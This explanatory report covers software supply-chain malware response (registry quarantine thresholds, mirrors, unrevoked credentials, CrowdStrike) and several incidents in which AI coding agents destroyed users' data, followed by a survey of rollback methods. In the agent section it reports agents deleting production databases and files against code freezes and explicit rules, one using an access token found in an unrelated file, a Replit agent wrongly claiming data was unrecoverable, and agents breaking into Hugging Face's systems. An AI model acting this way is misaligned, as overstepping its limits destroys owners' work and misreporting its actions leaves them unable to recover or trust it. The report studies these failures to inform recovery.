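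### When to act on an uncertain report

GitHub says it has a person confirm each detection on npm because of false alarms. By its count, developers publish more than 30,000 packages there each day. If the scanner wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless packages and npm removed everything flagged, npm would disrupt about 300 legitimate releases a day.

The tradeoff can be written as a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that a package is malicious, C the cost of blocking it if it is harmless, and H the harm that blocking it now would prevent if it is malicious. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C, while waiting has an expected cost of *p* × H. Blocking is the better choice when *p* × H is larger than (1 − *p*) × C, which rearranges to:

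*p* > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose H is 100. If the only tool is a deletion that is hard to undo, C might also be 100, and the registry should wait until malware is more likely than not (100 ÷ 200 = 50%). If a quarantine that staff can lift quickly cuts C to 5, the threshold falls to 5 ÷ 105, or about 5%. A registry with a reversible tool can therefore act on much weaker evidence, and so sooner.

GitHub's figures show how much this could matter. Suppose 300 of 30,000 new packages are malicious, and the scanner catches all of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 300 malicious packages and 297 harmless ones, so each flagged package would have about a 50% chance of being malicious. That barely justifies deletion in the example above, but it is ten times the probability needed to justify quarantine. npm's published procedure has no quarantine step between confirmation and removal,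 which makes human review easier to justify.

The example's weak point is its assumption that quarantine does little harm. Installs fail while a package is quarantined, and the left-pad outage did plenty of damage in two and a half hours even though npm fully reversed it. A registry that quarantined nearly 600 packages a day would also need people to review them quickly. Quarantine could hurt a project's reputation too, and one participant in the forum discussion of *PEP 792*, the proposal behind PyPI's status markers, worried that people would assume any quarantined project was malware.

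Popularity raises both C and H, since more people lose access to a harmless package and more people install a malicious one. If both double, the threshold stays the same. Quarantining only the newest release lowers C without lowering H much, because most users can still use the previous version. H also depends on how long a review would take. Blocking a package before review prevents only ten minutes of installs if an administrator can check it in that time, but a weekend's worth if nobody will look until Monday.

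PyPI designed its automatic quarantine to cover nights and weekends. Its 2024 draft rule would have quarantined a project after reports from two Observers, or from one Observer and one other user. Reports from ordinary users would have counted as one, however many there were, so those users could not have triggered a quarantine without an Observer.

PyPI released only one of its first 140 quarantined projects, which suggests that it was acting on strong evidence. If it had quarantined every project that was more than 5% likely to be malware, it would probably have had to release more of them. Another possible explanation is that most of the projects people report are obvious malware.

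### How quickly PyPI responds

In 2025, PyPI handled about two-thirds of malware reports within four hours. At least 160 reports, or 8%, took more than a day, and a few took as long as four days. A four-hour delay may do little harm when a package has only a handful of downloads, but at the rate people downloaded the malicious LiteLLM releases, it would mean about 188,000 downloads.

PyPI says that reports from its trusted reporters, which carry extra weight, triggered the quarantine of Telnyx in the March 2026 attack without a decision by an administrator. The quarantine still came 1h 57m after the first report, 45 minutes longer than LiteLLM's took.

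Two incidents are too few to show that automation is slower, and LiteLLM was a far more conspicuous target. But software can change a project's status almost instantly, so most of the 1h 57m was probably spent waiting for enough trusted reports. PyPI could shorten that wait by acting on a single trusted report, which would cause more false alarms, or by recruiting more trusted reporters so that a second report arrives sooner.

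## Why repair continues after the source is removed

A registry can stop further installs of a malicious package with one decision, but everyone who already installed it still has to find out that they did, remove the malware, replace the stolen credentials and undo whatever the attacker did with them.

### Copies outside the registry

Mirrors and caches keep copies of packages, so installs are faster and old projects still work when the original files disappear. These copies can also continue to supply a malicious package after the original is removed.

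The clearest measurement comes from the programming language Go. Go developers mostly publish packages, called modules, on GitHub, but installation tools usually fetch them through a Google proxy that keeps a copy of each version. *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) examines a campaign in which attackers copied legitimate modules, added malware and published the copies under new owners' names. Bae and Yagemann found 2,289 malicious versions. The GitHub repositories behind 74 of these had disappeared by June 2025, but the proxy still supplied all 74 a month later.

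Bae and Yagemann also give a much larger figure of 1,577 out of 1,586 (99.4%). This is weaker evidence because they checked the proxy in July and GitHub in August, so many of the repositories may still have been online when the proxy supplied the copies. After they reported the campaign, GitHub removed 684 repositories and Google's Go team separately dealt with 1,377 versions on the proxy.

PyPI's mirrors have had the same problem. In 2024 *IntelliRadar* found more than 1,000 malicious packages on mirrors of PyPI, including those of Tsinghua University and Tencent. The mirrors received no notice when PyPI removed a package. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) explains that some mirroring software, such as Bandersnatch, may not copy deletions. For 72% of the malicious files in that study, the time from discovery to the last download was longer than the time from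 release to discovery, though a single late download, perhaps by a researcher, can lengthen the first period. PyPI now publishes each project's status for mirrors to read, so the problem may be smaller, at least on mirrors that check.

Caches inside companies are harder to see from outside, but researchers can measure some of the effects of the Shai-Hulud worms by counting public GitHub repositories. The malware posts the data it collects in these repositories and uses stolen credentials to infect more npm packages.

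The second major outbreak, Shai-Hulud 2.0, began on November 24, 2025, and created more than 25,000 of these repositories on its first day. npm removed the infected packages, and new infections fell sharply. But *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*, by the cloud security company Wiz, counted another 100 to 200 repositories every day for a month. About 5% of these late infections came from companies' private registries and from caches on individual machines. Some build systems use a setting that makes npm prefer its local cache, so they kept using infected packages after their removal from npm.

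More than 90% of the late infections came from one code editor extension, asyncapi-preview 1.0.1. OpenVSX, a registry for such extensions, withdrew it on November 26 and restored version 1.0.0. Editors only update an extension to a higher version number, so those that already had 1.0.1 kept it.

Built software images cause similar trouble because they contain their own copies of everything they need. In March 2026, attackers tampered with Trivy, the security scanner they later used to reach LiteLLM. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, says it removed the malicious files from its distribution channels about three hours after the attack on March 19. According to Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), compromised images stayed on Docker Hub, a public registry of software images, until March 23. Some had higher version numbers than the first malicious release, so the attackers may have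 added them after the initial cleanup.

### How bots spread axios

Automated updates can multiply the copies before anyone reports a problem. Many projects use bots such as Dependabot and Renovate, which look for new versions of dependencies and propose changes to the project's files. These proposed changes, called pull requests, become part of the project when they are merged.

GitGuardian searched public GitHub repositories for upgrades to the malicious axios release of March 31, 2026. The first came from Dependabot five minutes after the upload. GitGuardian found at least 895 repositories that had upgraded, through Dependabot or otherwise, and could still examine 527 of them.

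| How the 527 repositories upgraded | Number |
|---|---|
| Change made directly, without a pull request | 313 |
| Pull request opened by a bot | 154 |
| Other pull request | 60 |

Bots opened 154 pull requests, of which 95 were merged, 50 of them by bots with no person involved. In one project, JHipster's code generator, Dependabot proposed the upgrade 40 minutes after the release, and an automatic rule merged it 16 minutes later. npm removed the release more than two hours after the merge.

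The 50 automatic merges are under a tenth of the 527, so bots working alone account for only a small part of the spread that GitGuardian could trace. Their share may be larger, because bots could have made some of the 313 direct changes and the count excludes private repositories.

npm's removal of axios 1.14.1 did not change a line in any of the 895 repositories. A project that still asked for that version would fail to install it from npm but could still get it from a cache. Each owner had to correct the version, then work out whether any machine had installed it in the meantime.

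### Stolen credentials keep working

Many owners never revoke a stolen or leaked credential, so it keeps working until it expires, if it ever does. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) covers passwords, keys and other secrets that developers accidentally published on GitHub. In January 2026 the company retested secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022. More than 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. The figures were 66% for secrets leaked in 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025.

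Lack of warning can't explain much of the failure to replace leaked secrets. GitGuardian automatically emails developers when it finds a secret in their public code, and it sent 2.5 million of these emails in 2025. It blames the difficulty of replacing a secret that people have copied into build systems, repositories and software images. On machines infected with Shai-Hulud 2.0, it found each working secret in about eight places on average. An owner who replaces a secret but misses one copy breaks whatever depends on that copy, so doing nothing can look safer.

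GitGuardian sells tools for managing secrets, and its sample consists of accidental leaks, many of which may protect nothing important. Owners should react faster to a known theft. After Shai-Hulud 2.0 they often did, though the results varied widely by type of credential. Wiz checked on December 28, 2025, about five weeks after the outbreak:

| Credential | Share revoked | Still valid |
|---|---|---|
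| GitHub tokens | More than 95% | Dozens |
| npm tokens | More than 90% | About a dozen |
| Cloud credentials | About 50% | Hundreds |
| Keys for AI services | Low | More than 200 |
| Keys for other online services, such as Slack | Low | Dozens |

Four weeks earlier, more than 60% of the stolen npm tokens had still worked, according to Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025). GitHub and npm issue their own tokens and can cancel them in bulk, which probably explains much of the improvement. Cloud providers are usually more reluctant to cancel a customer's key because that could shut down the customer's service.

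Attackers can use a credential that still works after the cleanup to start another incident. Wiz thinks the first Shai-Hulud outbreak, in September 2025, used GitHub tokens stolen in a different attack the month before. On December 25, a month after Shai-Hulud 2.0 began, the cryptocurrency company Trust Wallet reported $7 million in thefts through a malicious update to its browser extension. The worm's data included credentials for Trust Wallet's GitHub organization and the Chrome Web Store, and the company said with "high confidence" that the incidents were probably related.

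The Trivy attack also followed an unfinished repair. Aqua Security had disclosed an earlier breach on March 1, 2026, and replaced its credentials, but missed some that still worked. Mondoo, another security company, adds that Aqua did not revoke all the old credentials at once. The replacement took a few days, and an attacker with a working old credential could have stolen the new ones in that time. The attacker returned on March 19, and LiteLLM's malicious releases followed on March 24.

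Later worms have reached more packages and looked for more secrets. In June 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced at least 32 infected packages to one Red Hat employee's compromised GitHub account. Muncaster reported in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) that in August an npm worm called ChainDrop infected more than 400 packages with over two billion combined monthly installs. By September, Shai-Hulud was searching 469 locations for credentials, including the settings of AI tools, according to *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (The Hacker News, 2026). A victim has to check the same locations to know which credentials to replace.

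Even revocation can do harm if it comes too early. In October 2026 an attacker put a version of Shai-Hulud into tensorlake, another npm package (The Hacker News, *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm*, 2026). *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that the malware installed a program that monitored the stolen GitHub token and deleted the user's home directory if the owner revoked the token. Victims therefore had to remove the program before revoking the token, and the attacker could keep using the token in the meantime.

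### Finding out who is affected

Victims can't start any of this work until they know about the infection. A public report names the malicious package, but each organization has to find out whether any of its machines installed it, and attackers can make that difficult.

The axios malware removed its own installation script and replaced the package's description file with a clean copy. Datadog Security Labs found that anyone who later inspected the installed files would see no trace of the script. They would have to check lock files and build logs for the malicious version number, or look for signs of the program the script had downloaded. Estimates of the damage are therefore vague. SecurityWeek wrote that nobody knew exactly how many axios users were affected, but cited 135 machines where the security firm Huntress had found evidence of compromise, and Wiz's observation that the malicious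 version had run in 3% of affected environments.

If Shai-Hulud 2.0 found no GitHub credentials on a machine, it looked for a repository with an earlier victim's credentials and used that person's account to publish the new victim's secrets. A company's passwords could therefore appear under the name of someone with no connection to it. To find them, the company would have needed to search the whole collection of more than 30,000 repositories, by Wiz's count.

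Takedowns can also destroy evidence. By August 2025, 69% of the malicious Go versions that Bae and Yagemann found no longer had a visible GitHub repository. Their earlier search of GitHub had missed 83% of the versions. They suggest that the Go team publish a machine-readable list of every version it has removed, with the date of each removal. Developers could then check the list against their own records, even after the code had disappeared.

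### Damage that reaches other people

Some repairs depend on people who never installed the malicious package. On March 31, 2026, an automated build job at OpenAI downloaded and ran the malicious axios release. The job had access to the certificate OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications so that macOS can recognize them as genuine. Anyone who stole the certificate could have passed off malware as ChatGPT.

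OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (April 10, 2026) that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, but said it would replace the certificate anyway. It gave users until May 8, 38 days after the attack, to update. Revoking the certificate immediately could have stopped people from installing the existing applications or opening them for the first time.

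OpenAI accepted this delay because it had already contained most of the risk. macOS normally blocks applications that Apple has not notarized, meaning checked for malware. OpenAI had stopped new notarizations under the old certificate, so a fake application would run only if a user overrode the block. The company also promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw signs of misuse.

OpenAI faced the same choice six weeks later, when malware in another package, TanStack, infected two employees' computers and stole a limited number of credentials from its code repositories. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that OpenAI isolated the affected systems and rotated all the credentials in those repositories. Some of the repositories also contained signing certificates. OpenAI again gave Mac users about a month, until June 12, before fully revoking them, because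 it could not replace the certificates without changes on users' computers, as it could the credentials.

### Why a cleaned machine remains suspect

Deleting a malicious package does not show that the machine is safe. *A Time Series Analysis of Malware Uploads to Programming Language Ecosystems* (Ruohonen and Saddiqa, 2025) quotes the warning in most reports of npm malware. The warning advises users to consider the computer "fully compromised" and to replace all its secrets from a different computer. Removing the package may leave other malicious software behind, because an outsider may have had full control of the computer.

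The malware in the axios attack was a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. On Windows, it added an entry that would download the malware again whenever the user logged in, even after axios was removed. The attacker could also send different commands to each victim, so an owner who finds none of the known traces can't rule out something that researchers have never seen. The attacker may also have altered the logs and tools the owner uses to search.

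Responders usually erase the machine and rebuild it from a trusted copy, so they don't have to prove that the old system was clean. This can be easy for automated build machines, since many run in temporary containers that disappear after each job. GitGuardian classed 59% of the machines in its Shai-Hulud 2.0 data as build machines. Rebuilding a developer's laptop takes longer, and erasing it may destroy work that exists nowhere else. In both cases, the stolen credentials still need replacing.

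Owners who assume the worst will sometimes do unnecessary work. Datadog Security Labs found that a programming error made the Linux version of the axios malware crash in containers after it had sent the attacker a list of files. Many victims may therefore have lost very little, but they could not know this until someone had analyzed the malware. Waiting for that analysis would have given the attacker more time on the machines where the malware did work.

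### Waiting for the last party

Even if every victim worked quickly, the number of victims would prolong the repair. Suppose N victims start at the same moment and work independently. Each victim's repair time is exponentially distributed with mean *m*, so its chance of finishing in the next hour doesn't depend on how long it has already been working.

With N parties at work, the first finishes after *m*/N on average. N − 1 are then left, and the next finishes after a further *m*/(N − 1). This continues until one party remains, which takes another *m* on average. Adding up the waits gives the expected time until everyone has finished:

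*m* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N)

If the mean is one day, the results are:

| Number of parties | Expected time until the last finishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day |
| 10 | 2.9 days |
| 100 | 5.2 days |
| 1,000 | 7.5 days |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 days |

The total time grows slowly with the number of parties, and each tenfold increase eventually adds only about 2.3 days. With 1,000 parties, the first 990 finish in about 4.6 days on average, and the last ten take another 2.9. A company that reports 99% of its systems repaired may therefore be little more than halfway through the total repair time.

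Real repairs rarely meet these assumptions. Parties don't start together, because some learn of the problem late. They aren't fully independent, because good instructions or a slow supplier can affect them all. They also differ in speed, which matters more than their number. If 990 parties take a mean of one day but the other ten take a mean of 30, the last finishes after about 88 days.

GitGuardian's data also contradict the assumption that the chance of finishing stays constant. Of the 2022 secrets that still worked in January 2025, owners disabled only about 9% over the next year. But 23% of the secrets leaked during 2025 had stopped working by the latest test, when they were probably about six months old on average. The comparison is rough because these are different groups of secrets, but it suggests that owners who don't act early tend not to act at all. The formula is therefore likely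 to be far too optimistic for leaked credentials.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

Repair can lag far behind the removal of the source, even when there is no attacker and nothing has been stolen. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and regularly receives new detection rules. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike released a faulty update for Windows at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Computers that had received the update crashed, 8.5 million of them by Microsoft's estimate.

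CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online* reports that the company reached 97% by the following Wednesday evening, more than five days after it withdrew the update. A sensor is CrowdStrike's program on one computer. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, puts the figure at about 99% on July 29, ten days after the update.

These percentages cover all of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, including those on computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers that were working again was probably lower. The last 1% would be at least 85,000 computers, although some may have been offline for unrelated reasons.

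A bad CrowdStrike update reached millions of computers over the internet. The company knew what was wrong and had a correction ready, but it distributed the correction through the same channel. Many of the affected machines crashed as they started up, before they could download it, so people had to repair them by hand.

### When one owner controls every copy

In the same incident, computers that were switched off or disconnected during those 78 minutes never received the faulty update. They needed no repair when they came back online, because CrowdStrike had already replaced the bad file in the one place from which they would fetch it. Similarly, when npm restored left-pad, that single change let thousands of projects install the package again.

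Repair can be about as fast as detection when one owner controls every copy, has a good version to restore and can still reach the systems that need it. The damage must also have stayed within those systems, since no owner can take back a password that an attacker has read.

The asyncapi-preview extension met most of these conditions. Its publisher did not control the developers' machines, but their editors would automatically install any higher version the publisher released. Wiz reported the problem to the publisher on December 23, 2025, and a clean version, 1.1.0, came out the next day. By December 29, new infections had fallen from more than 100 a day to a handful.

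The publisher could have released the replacement version four weeks earlier, when OpenVSX withdrew the malicious one. The withdrawal protected people who had not installed the extension, but anyone who already had it needed a newer version to replace it. The update could not recover the credentials the worm had already taken, and hundreds of them still worked at the end of December.

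## Incidents in which AI agents did the damage

When an AI agent deletes its own user's files, usually only one owner has to make repairs and no attacker holds stolen keys. Recovery can then be quick if a good copy exists and somebody knows where it is.

The four cases below all became public through posts by the people affected, so some details are missing.

| Case | Time the deletion took | How the owner found out | Recovery time | What decided the outcome |
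|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Seconds, by the agent's account | The agent admitted it when questioned | Not reported | The data was still recoverable, though the agent said it wasn't |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | 9 seconds | The founder noticed within 10 minutes | About two days | The hosting company still had backups |
| A developer's Windows project, September 2026 | 103 seconds | The agent reported it after finishing | No recovery reported | The deletion reached the local history, and there was no current remote copy |
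| A law professor's notes, November 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Dropbox had copies |

### How PocketOS got its data back

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live production database. The founder described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The agent ran in the code editor Cursor, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and was working on a staging system, a separate copy for testing. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single request to Railway, which took nine seconds.

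Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, so these seemed to have been deleted too. The newest backup PocketOS could find elsewhere was three months old. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and another employee on X within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover anything. In the meantime, PocketOS restored the old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

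Railway recovered the data. Crane announced this on Sunday, according to Good Morning America, though *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) dates the post to Monday, probably because of time zones. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said the customer was "back up with all their data". Railway had an interest in making the recovery sound complete, but Crane, who had harshly criticized Railway and contacted lawyers, also said the data was back.

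According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Railway also keeps off-site backups of all customer data in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. Abdelwahab doesn't say which set of backups Railway used or how recent the restored copy was.

Crane and Cooper both say the restoration took 30 minutes from the time they got in touch, which is roughly 1% of the total wait of about 50 hours. Cooper seems to have known of the problem well before then, because Crane's Saturday post already quotes Cooper's reply that such a deletion "shouldn't be possible". Most of the wait was apparently spent reaching someone who knew that usable copies existed and had the access to restore them.

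Eleven days earlier, in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another Railway customer, antjanlaban, told the company's support forum about deleting the wrong volume through the same interface, apparently without an agent's involvement. The customer asked whether any infrastructure backup existed, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. If Railway kept off-site backups for every customer, as Abdelwahab says, it may have had a copy of this volume too. The employee may not have known about those backups, or Railway may have reserved them for disasters.

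### Deletions that finish before anyone can react

The Windows case shows how little time there is to interrupt a deletion. A developer had asked Claude Code to do 11 repair jobs on software for analyzing stock-options data. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the agent was supposed to copy the files it needed and leave the originals alone. The first 10 jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the developer's name for a test copy of the project.

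*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) describes how an agent deleted files from a live project while trying to update a mirror. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The agent's script followed the junctions into the live project and deleted files there. The script's log listed 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the mirror and 48,218 to the live project.

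The script ran for 103 seconds and deleted about 540 files a second, about 470 of them live. If someone had noticed the error after 20 seconds and taken ten more to stop the script, it would still have deleted about 14,000 live files, assuming a constant rate. The error would also have been hard to notice, because a cleanup script is expected to delete files. The agent's message, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something", came after the script had finished.

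PocketOS had even less chance to intervene, because its agent sent a single request and PocketOS had nothing left to stop once Railway accepted it.

A few deletions have been slow enough to interrupt. A user named Saw_Moe reported on Google's developer forum that an agent's deletion command ran for more than 16 minutes before the agent identified it as the cause of the damage. By then the project's source code was gone. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, described an agent that noticed files disappearing and tried to stop its own script, but the deletion still ran for four minutes.

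At least three of the four agents in the table had instructions that should have ruled out the deletion. Replit's agent was working under a code freeze, a ban on changes to the live system. PocketOS had given its agent explicit safety rules, and the Windows developer had told Claude Code not to touch the working files. The last two agents also seem to have been mistaken about what they were deleting. The Windows script treated links as folders. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging system, and a rule against deleting live data doesn't help much if the agent believes the data is a test copy.

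Owners found out quickly in these cases because missing files and databases soon cause trouble. Detection took far longer when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) says the intrusion lasted from July 9 to July 13, 2026. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI detected related activity on July 19, six days after the intrusion ended, and realized on July 20 that it was the same incident.

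### Which copies survived

Since nobody stopped these deletions in time, recovery depended on copies that the agent had not reached. The Windows developer used Git, a version control system that records every saved state of a project. But Git keeps this history in a folder inside the project, and the script deleted much of that folder too. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files, because their contents were gone. A remote copy would have survived, but the developer admitted not having a current one.

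According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, Claude deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and the entire current syllabus of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Baude recovered them through Dropbox, which synchronizes a user's files with copies on its own servers. Synchronization normally passes on deletions, so the files probably came from the older versions that Dropbox keeps for a limited time. Claude probably had no way to delete those versions.

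Recovery software is now less likely to restore a deleted file that has no other copy. On a traditional hard disk, deleting a file only marks its space as free, and the contents remain until something overwrites them. Most modern computers have solid-state drives, which can erase freed space soon after the operating system reports it with a command called TRIM. Docker describes an agent that deleted a Mac user's home directory within seconds, and the drive had erased the contents before anyone tried to recover them. The CyberSec Guru reports the same outcome for the four-minute deletion, where recovery tools could list the file names but found only zeros in the files. On such a drive, a file with no other copy may become unrecoverable before its owner notices that it is missing.

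An agent's logs can serve as an accidental backup. *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, by buildersitch, describes a command that was meant to rewrite a project's Git history but also permanently deleted the old versions. Claude Code had logged the contents of files as it wrote, edited and read them. buildersitch spent a few hours guiding the agent through these logs and recovered most of the files in full, but the Git history was lost. A wider deletion could have deleted the logs too.

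The time available to undo a deletion can also depend on how the agent makes it. In April 2026, Railway customers had 48 hours to reverse the deletion of a volume if they made it through the dashboard, but deletions through the programming interface took effect immediately. Agents mostly use programming interfaces, and the PocketOS agent did too, so its deletion had no delay. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface.

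### What agents report about the damage

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a platform whose agent builds software from plain-language instructions. Fortune reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds" and that rolling the database back to an earlier state would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable.

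Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed. Trusting that answer could have made a reversible deletion permanent. A user who thinks the data is gone may stop looking for it or start rebuilding it by hand while the time limit for undoing the deletion runs out. Lemkin told Fortune that it would have been better to challenge the agent's claim, given what AI systems are like.

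The PocketOS agent made a similar mistake when it called deleting a database volume the most "irreversible action possible", in a confession it wrote when asked to explain itself and which Crane published. But Railway's documentation and support staff also described such deletions as permanent. An agent can consult documentation and whatever its tools show it, and a hosting company's off-site backups are unlikely to appear in either. The agent may therefore have reported the available information correctly and still have been wrong. A user in this position needs an answer from somebody at the hosting company who can check the backups.

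Agents have been more useful for reporting damage than for predicting whether it can be reversed. The Windows agent told its user about the damage without being asked, and the agent in Saw_Moe's report identified the command responsible. Both could check what they had just done, but the chance of recovery depends on systems that agents may not be able to see.

Letting the agent start repairs immediately is risky. Abdelwahab argues that people who realize they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going and sometimes make things worse. Railway has a reason to blame its customers' agents, and the Windows agent did stop. But an agent running Claude Opus 5 did what Abdelwahab describes, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. While trying to undo an earlier error, it mistook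 the user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. It is safer to stop the agent and copy whatever is left, and only then let it help, as buildersitch's agent did.

### What the reports can't show

Press coverage often stops before the recovery is complete. Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months of data, but later statements by Railway and Crane contradict this. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in a public collection of incidents, lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage but not the recovery. A report archived in another collection, the AI Incident Database, also predates the recovery. Anyone who used these entries to count permanent losses would wrongly include PocketOS.

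In Crane's account, 30 hours is how long PocketOS had waited for Railway to say whether recovery was possible, so calling it a 30-hour outage is also a misreading. PocketOS's customers were working again by then, though with large gaps in their data. PC Gamer quotes Crane as having spent two days straight getting them back online, so no single figure describes the length of the disruption well.

Several reports of the same incident may all depend on one person's word. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says that Claude Code "allegedly" deleted the 48,000 files, and cites a Reddit post that is no longer online. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and InternetUA both cite TechRadar. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The four articles, in three languages, add little to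 the original post, though the explanation is detailed and technically plausible, since deletion scripts that follow links are an old problem.

Users can also blame an agent for damage done by another program. In March 2026, Hacker News users discussed a report that Claude Code kept destroying a developer's unsaved changes. The developer later found that one of their own tools, which they had left running, was regularly resetting the project folder to match a remote copy. Misattributed cases like this could remain in collections of agent incidents if nobody investigates them further.

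Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells AI security products, including one called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if such damage seems common. The collection includes only cases with damage, and nobody reports the times when agents cause none, so even perfectly accurate reports would not show how often agents cause harm. For example, ten serious losses a day would be one in 10,000 deletions if agents carried out 100,000 deletions a day, but one in a million if they carried out ten million.

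Errors that do no lasting harm are missing too. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, as in the Windows case, but restores it from Git a minute later, its user has little reason to post about it. Public cases therefore probably make agents' deletions look harder to reverse than they usually are.

The same selection may make people seem quicker to notice the damage than they are. A missing database is obvious, and its owner can connect it to what the agent just did. If an agent changed a few figures in a spreadsheet, the owner might not find out for months. By then the logs could be gone and the backups might contain the error. Such cases would rarely reach the press as agent incidents, and nobody knows how many there are.

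## How rollback works and where it fails

The owners who recovered their data after these incidents did so because a copy of the old state had survived. Rollback returns a system to a recorded earlier state, so it can't work without such a record. The main methods differ in what they record, how long they keep it and how they affect work that other people have done since. If nobody can restore the earlier state, the alternative is a compensating action, which offsets the original action without erasing it. For example, a refund returns the money, but the original payment still took place.

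| Method | What it records | How it restores | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database transaction | The old values of the data it changes | Puts the old values back | Once the transaction commits |
| Snapshot | The whole state at one moment | Replaces the current state with the copy | When the last copy from before the damage expires |
| Point-in-time recovery | A snapshot and a log of every later change | Loads the snapshot and replays the log up to a chosen moment | When the snapshot or the log expires |
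| Version history | Every saved version | Makes an old version the current one | When someone deletes or trims the history |
| Soft deletion | The deleted item, hidden from view | Makes the item visible again | At the end of the retention period |
| Saga | A compensating action for each completed step | Runs these actions in reverse order | At a step with no adequate compensation |

### Transactions

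A transaction groups several database changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Moving $100 between two accounts takes two changes, and a crash between them must not make the money disappear. The database therefore records each change in a log before applying it. Vanlightly calls this practice journaling and lists it as a model for undoing agents' mistakes. In a common design, each log entry contains the old value and the new one. To roll back, the database reads the transaction's entries from last to first and restores the old values.

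A program ends a transaction by committing it, which makes its changes permanent. Until then, the database usually hides the changes from other users or makes those users wait. A rollback can undo the changes exactly because nobody else has built on them yet.

That protection ends once the transaction is committed, and an agent's tools may commit every command immediately. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tried an existing tool that lets agents edit SQLite databases. In both trials the tool had already committed the update when it returned its result, so a ROLLBACK command had no open transaction to act on. Keeping a transaction open for as long as the agent works would avoid this, but other users might have to wait just as long. A database also can't roll back changes in another company's systems.

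### Snapshots and logs

Suppose a company takes a snapshot of its database every night at 02:00, and an agent deletes a table at 14:00. Restoring the snapshot brings the table back but loses 12 hours of ordinary work. Point-in-time recovery reduces the loss, because the operator can load the 02:00 copy and replay the transaction log up to 13:59.

If nobody notices the missing table until 17:00, returning the whole database to 13:59 would erase three hours of valid changes to other tables. It is usually better to recover the old state as a separate copy and take only the missing table from it. Even then, staff may have started re-entering the missing records by hand, in which case somebody has to match their entries with the recovered table.

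Subtle damage makes it harder to choose which point to roll back to. The log shows when an agent deleted a table, but if the agent has been entering slightly wrong prices, the operator first has to find the earliest one. Every snapshot taken since then contains the error, and the last clean one may have expired. The snapshots also need to be somewhere the agent can't delete them. PocketOS's ordinary backups were in the volume its agent deleted. Vanlightly recommends secure, read-only backups.

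### Version history and soft deletion

Restoring an old version of a document normally adds it to the history as the newest version. The versions in between survive, so someone can also undo the restoration. In an append-only log, a bad entry likewise stays in place, and a later entry corrects it. But a program that has already acted on the bad entry may have to reverse its action separately.

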